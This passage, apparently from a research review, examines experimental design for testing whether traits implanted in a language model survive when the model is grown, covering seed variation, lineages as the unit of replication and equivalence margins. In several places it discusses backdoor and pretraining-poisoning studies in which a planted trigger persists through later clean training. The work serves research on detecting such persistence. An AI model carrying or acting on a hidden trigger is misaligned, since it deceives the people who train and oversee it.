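| No | No | No | No | No | No | The trait fades in every model, and the effect of growth is unknown |

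If all six models show the trait, a developer at least learns that a clean base would not have prevented it. This result is likely for any behaviour that follows closely from how often words occur together, because such behaviour developed in much the same way across the models that Michaelov and colleagues analysed. To learn about growth from such a trait, researchers need to test checkpoints from before the clean models acquired it. If no model shows the trait, earlier checkpoints or a relearning test may help.

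Which row fits can also change with the number of added tokens. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) compares Icelandic models that started from English weights with models trained from scratch. Starting from English weights lowered the loss by 0.29 to 0.88 nats at 10 tokens per parameter, depending on model size, but by only 0.08 to 0.14 at 80. A trait that depends on a head start could therefore look inherited at 10 tokens per parameter and learned from the text at 80.

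Real scores rarely give a clear yes or no. If the grown implanted model scores 72 on the stereotype test and the grown clean model scores 69, whether the 3-point difference is evidence of inheritance depends on how much scores vary between training runs.

### Why the lineage is the unit of replication

The independent unit is the trained lineage, starting from new random weights, so adding test prompts can't show how much scores vary between training runs. The implanted and clean lineages in a pair share their starting weights, so each pair provides one independent estimate of the difference between them. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the same principle in comparing the bias scores of ten models. For differences between groups of those models, it gives the effective sample size as ten, regardless of the number of test items.

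Growing one base pair several times with different seeds does not produce new lineages. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) faced the same kind of dependence between runs in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*. They pretrained BERT language models at five sizes with ten seeds each, and fine-tuned every model five times. When they treated all 50 fine-tuned models of each size as independent, they estimated that the largest models did worse than the smallest on at least 6 per cent of individual test examples. The estimate fell to about 4 per cent when they combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model, leaving ten independent lineages. A growth experiment has little reason to share a base, since the two bases account for only 4 per cent of the compute for a full set.

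In the same work, two models with different pretraining seeds gave different predictions on 10 to 11 per cent of the examples, yet the standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. A planted reply to a single phrase is more like one test example than an average over thousands, so it may vary more between seeds than general ability does. Implanting several phrases would give a steadier measure.

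*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for models closer to those in the running example. It includes 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into batches. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender bias scores varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias. If they are right, a better test would help more than extra training runs.

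Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also failed, with sudden spikes in loss and unusually poor accuracy. None of the 40 runs with smaller models did. If a fifth of runs failed this way, an experiment with three runs of each kind would have about an even chance of at least one failure within each kind. Researchers should decide in advance how to recognise a failed run from its loss, not its trait score. If they exclude an implanted model, they should also exclude its clean partner.

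Even the direction of an effect can change from seed to seed. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models briefly on strings of matched brackets before training them on one of six human languages. Earlier work had reported that this reduces the training tokens needed by a third, but its result at 1 billion parameters came from a single run. They ran each setup with three seeds. Of the 48 setups for their smallest models, 20 gained from the brackets in all three runs, 6 lost in all three, and 22 gained in some runs and lost in others. If each run were equally likely to gain or lose by chance, about 6 setups would gain in all three runs and about 6 would lose in all three. Some of the gains are therefore probably real, but the consistent losses are no more common than chance would produce. This comparison is approximate because setups that share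 a baseline are not fully independent.

Three pairs of lineages are therefore a bare minimum. If the implant made no difference, all three pairs would still differ in the predicted direction one time in eight. With five pairs, all five would do so one time in 32. More pairs also narrow the margin of error. If the difference between the implanted and clean models has a standard deviation of 4 points across pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference is about ±9.9 points with three pairs and ±4.2 with six.

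Zhou acknowledges that three seeds are too few to estimate how widely savings would vary across training runs. The confidence intervals for each seed don't measure this variation either, because they came from resampling the facts with each trained model held fixed.

### No detected difference is not equivalence

Suppose the grown implanted and grown clean models differ by an average of 1 point. With three pairs, the interval in the last example runs from about −9 to 11 points, so the experiment neither detects inheritance nor rules out a substantial amount of it. To claim that the models are equivalent, researchers must first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, and the whole interval must fall within that margin. If they chose 6 points, six pairs would be enough, because the interval would run from about −3 to 5.

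A negative control can be inconclusive for the same reason. In Zhou's wrong-answer test, the interval for one seed ran from 0.72 updates slower than the controls to 0.74 updates faster. Having learned the right answer saved only 0.69 updates, so the test could not rule out an effect of that size. Zhou therefore does not claim that the two histories are equivalent.

The measure affects how narrow the margin can be. Signed differences in a trait score can be positive or negative, so they average out over many pairs. Distances between two models' predictions can't be negative, so random variation between seeds keeps their average above zero however many pairs there are. This is why Zhou's planned margin was too narrow to use. Variation between seeds sets only a lower limit for the margin, and researchers still have to decide how large a difference matters in practice. They also need to keep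 the wording of the test prompts the same, since changing it moved a single model's answers by 0.191 on the same scale, almost five times as much as changing the seed did.

### The existing experiments

No published experiment appears to have implanted a trait in a language model, grown the model and then tested for the trait, with or without the other controls. However, most of the individual models in the design have a published counterpart.

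| Model in the complete experiment | Nearest published work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grown implanted | Süalp and Rezaei | An implanted trait, and a test of the base model |
| Grown clean | None | A grown model from a matched clean base |
| Ungrown implanted and clean | *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings*; Plantinga and colleagues | Growth |
| Two-stage and its clean twin | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | A grown model to compare them with |
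| Added-data | Liew and Kato; Mallik and colleagues | A test for a trait |

Growth researchers have mostly wanted to save compute, so they compare grown models with from-scratch models on loss and standard benchmarks. Liew and Kato, for example, did not use matched bases that differed in a single trait. Mallik and colleagues assume that developers have only a finished base model and don't know how much compute went into training it. That assumption suits someone who downloads a public model, but researchers studying inheritance need to control the base's training documents.

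Süalp and Rezaei came closest to a complete experiment, but they had only one model of each kind and no clean base, so they could not separate inheritance from the effects of growth or chance.

Studies of forgetting have the opposite gap, because they follow a known trait through later training without growing the model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* follows facts, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows a trigger, which can survive later training on clean data. The models with and without the trigger are well matched in general ability, averaging 58.5 and 58.3 per cent on benchmarks at 4 billion parameters.

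Plantinga and colleagues, whose study has the fullest set of controls among these, also varied the length of early training. In three of four language pairs, the trace of the first language was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, then slowly declined with further early training. If something similar happens in text models, an experiment that tests only one length of base training could miss the length at which a trait lasts best.

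*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) looks for inheritance between stages of training, again without growth. It compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on example conversations. When a bias in the fine-tuned model persisted after the question was reframed, the pretrained model was more likely to have preferred the same answer. This agreement is a useful clue but does not establish inheritance. The study could trace a few answers to particular fine-tuning examples, including one answer that the pretrained model had already preferred. The fine-tuning data might therefore have produced the same bias in a model that did not already have it.

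*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. Reward models built on different base models favoured different values, and training on more human preference data narrowed the gap. This resembles comparing two lineages at several counts of added tokens, but the base models differed in many ways, so neither can serve as a clean version of the other.

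Evidence from the weights can't replace the missing models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a pattern that training leaves in a model's weights, but the pattern also appears in models trained independently of one another, so it doesn't by itself show that one model descends from another. Even proof of descent wouldn't show that a particular trait was inherited rather than relearned.

The easiest way to fill the largest gap may be to add growth to an existing study of forgetting. Zhou's code is public, and the design already includes matched histories and three seeds. Researchers could grow each copy of the model immediately after it learned its facts, then train it on the same stream of new facts. The original runs would serve as the ungrown counterparts. Because the stream is short, the result would apply only to the period just after growth, not to the billions of tokens of training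 that usually follow.
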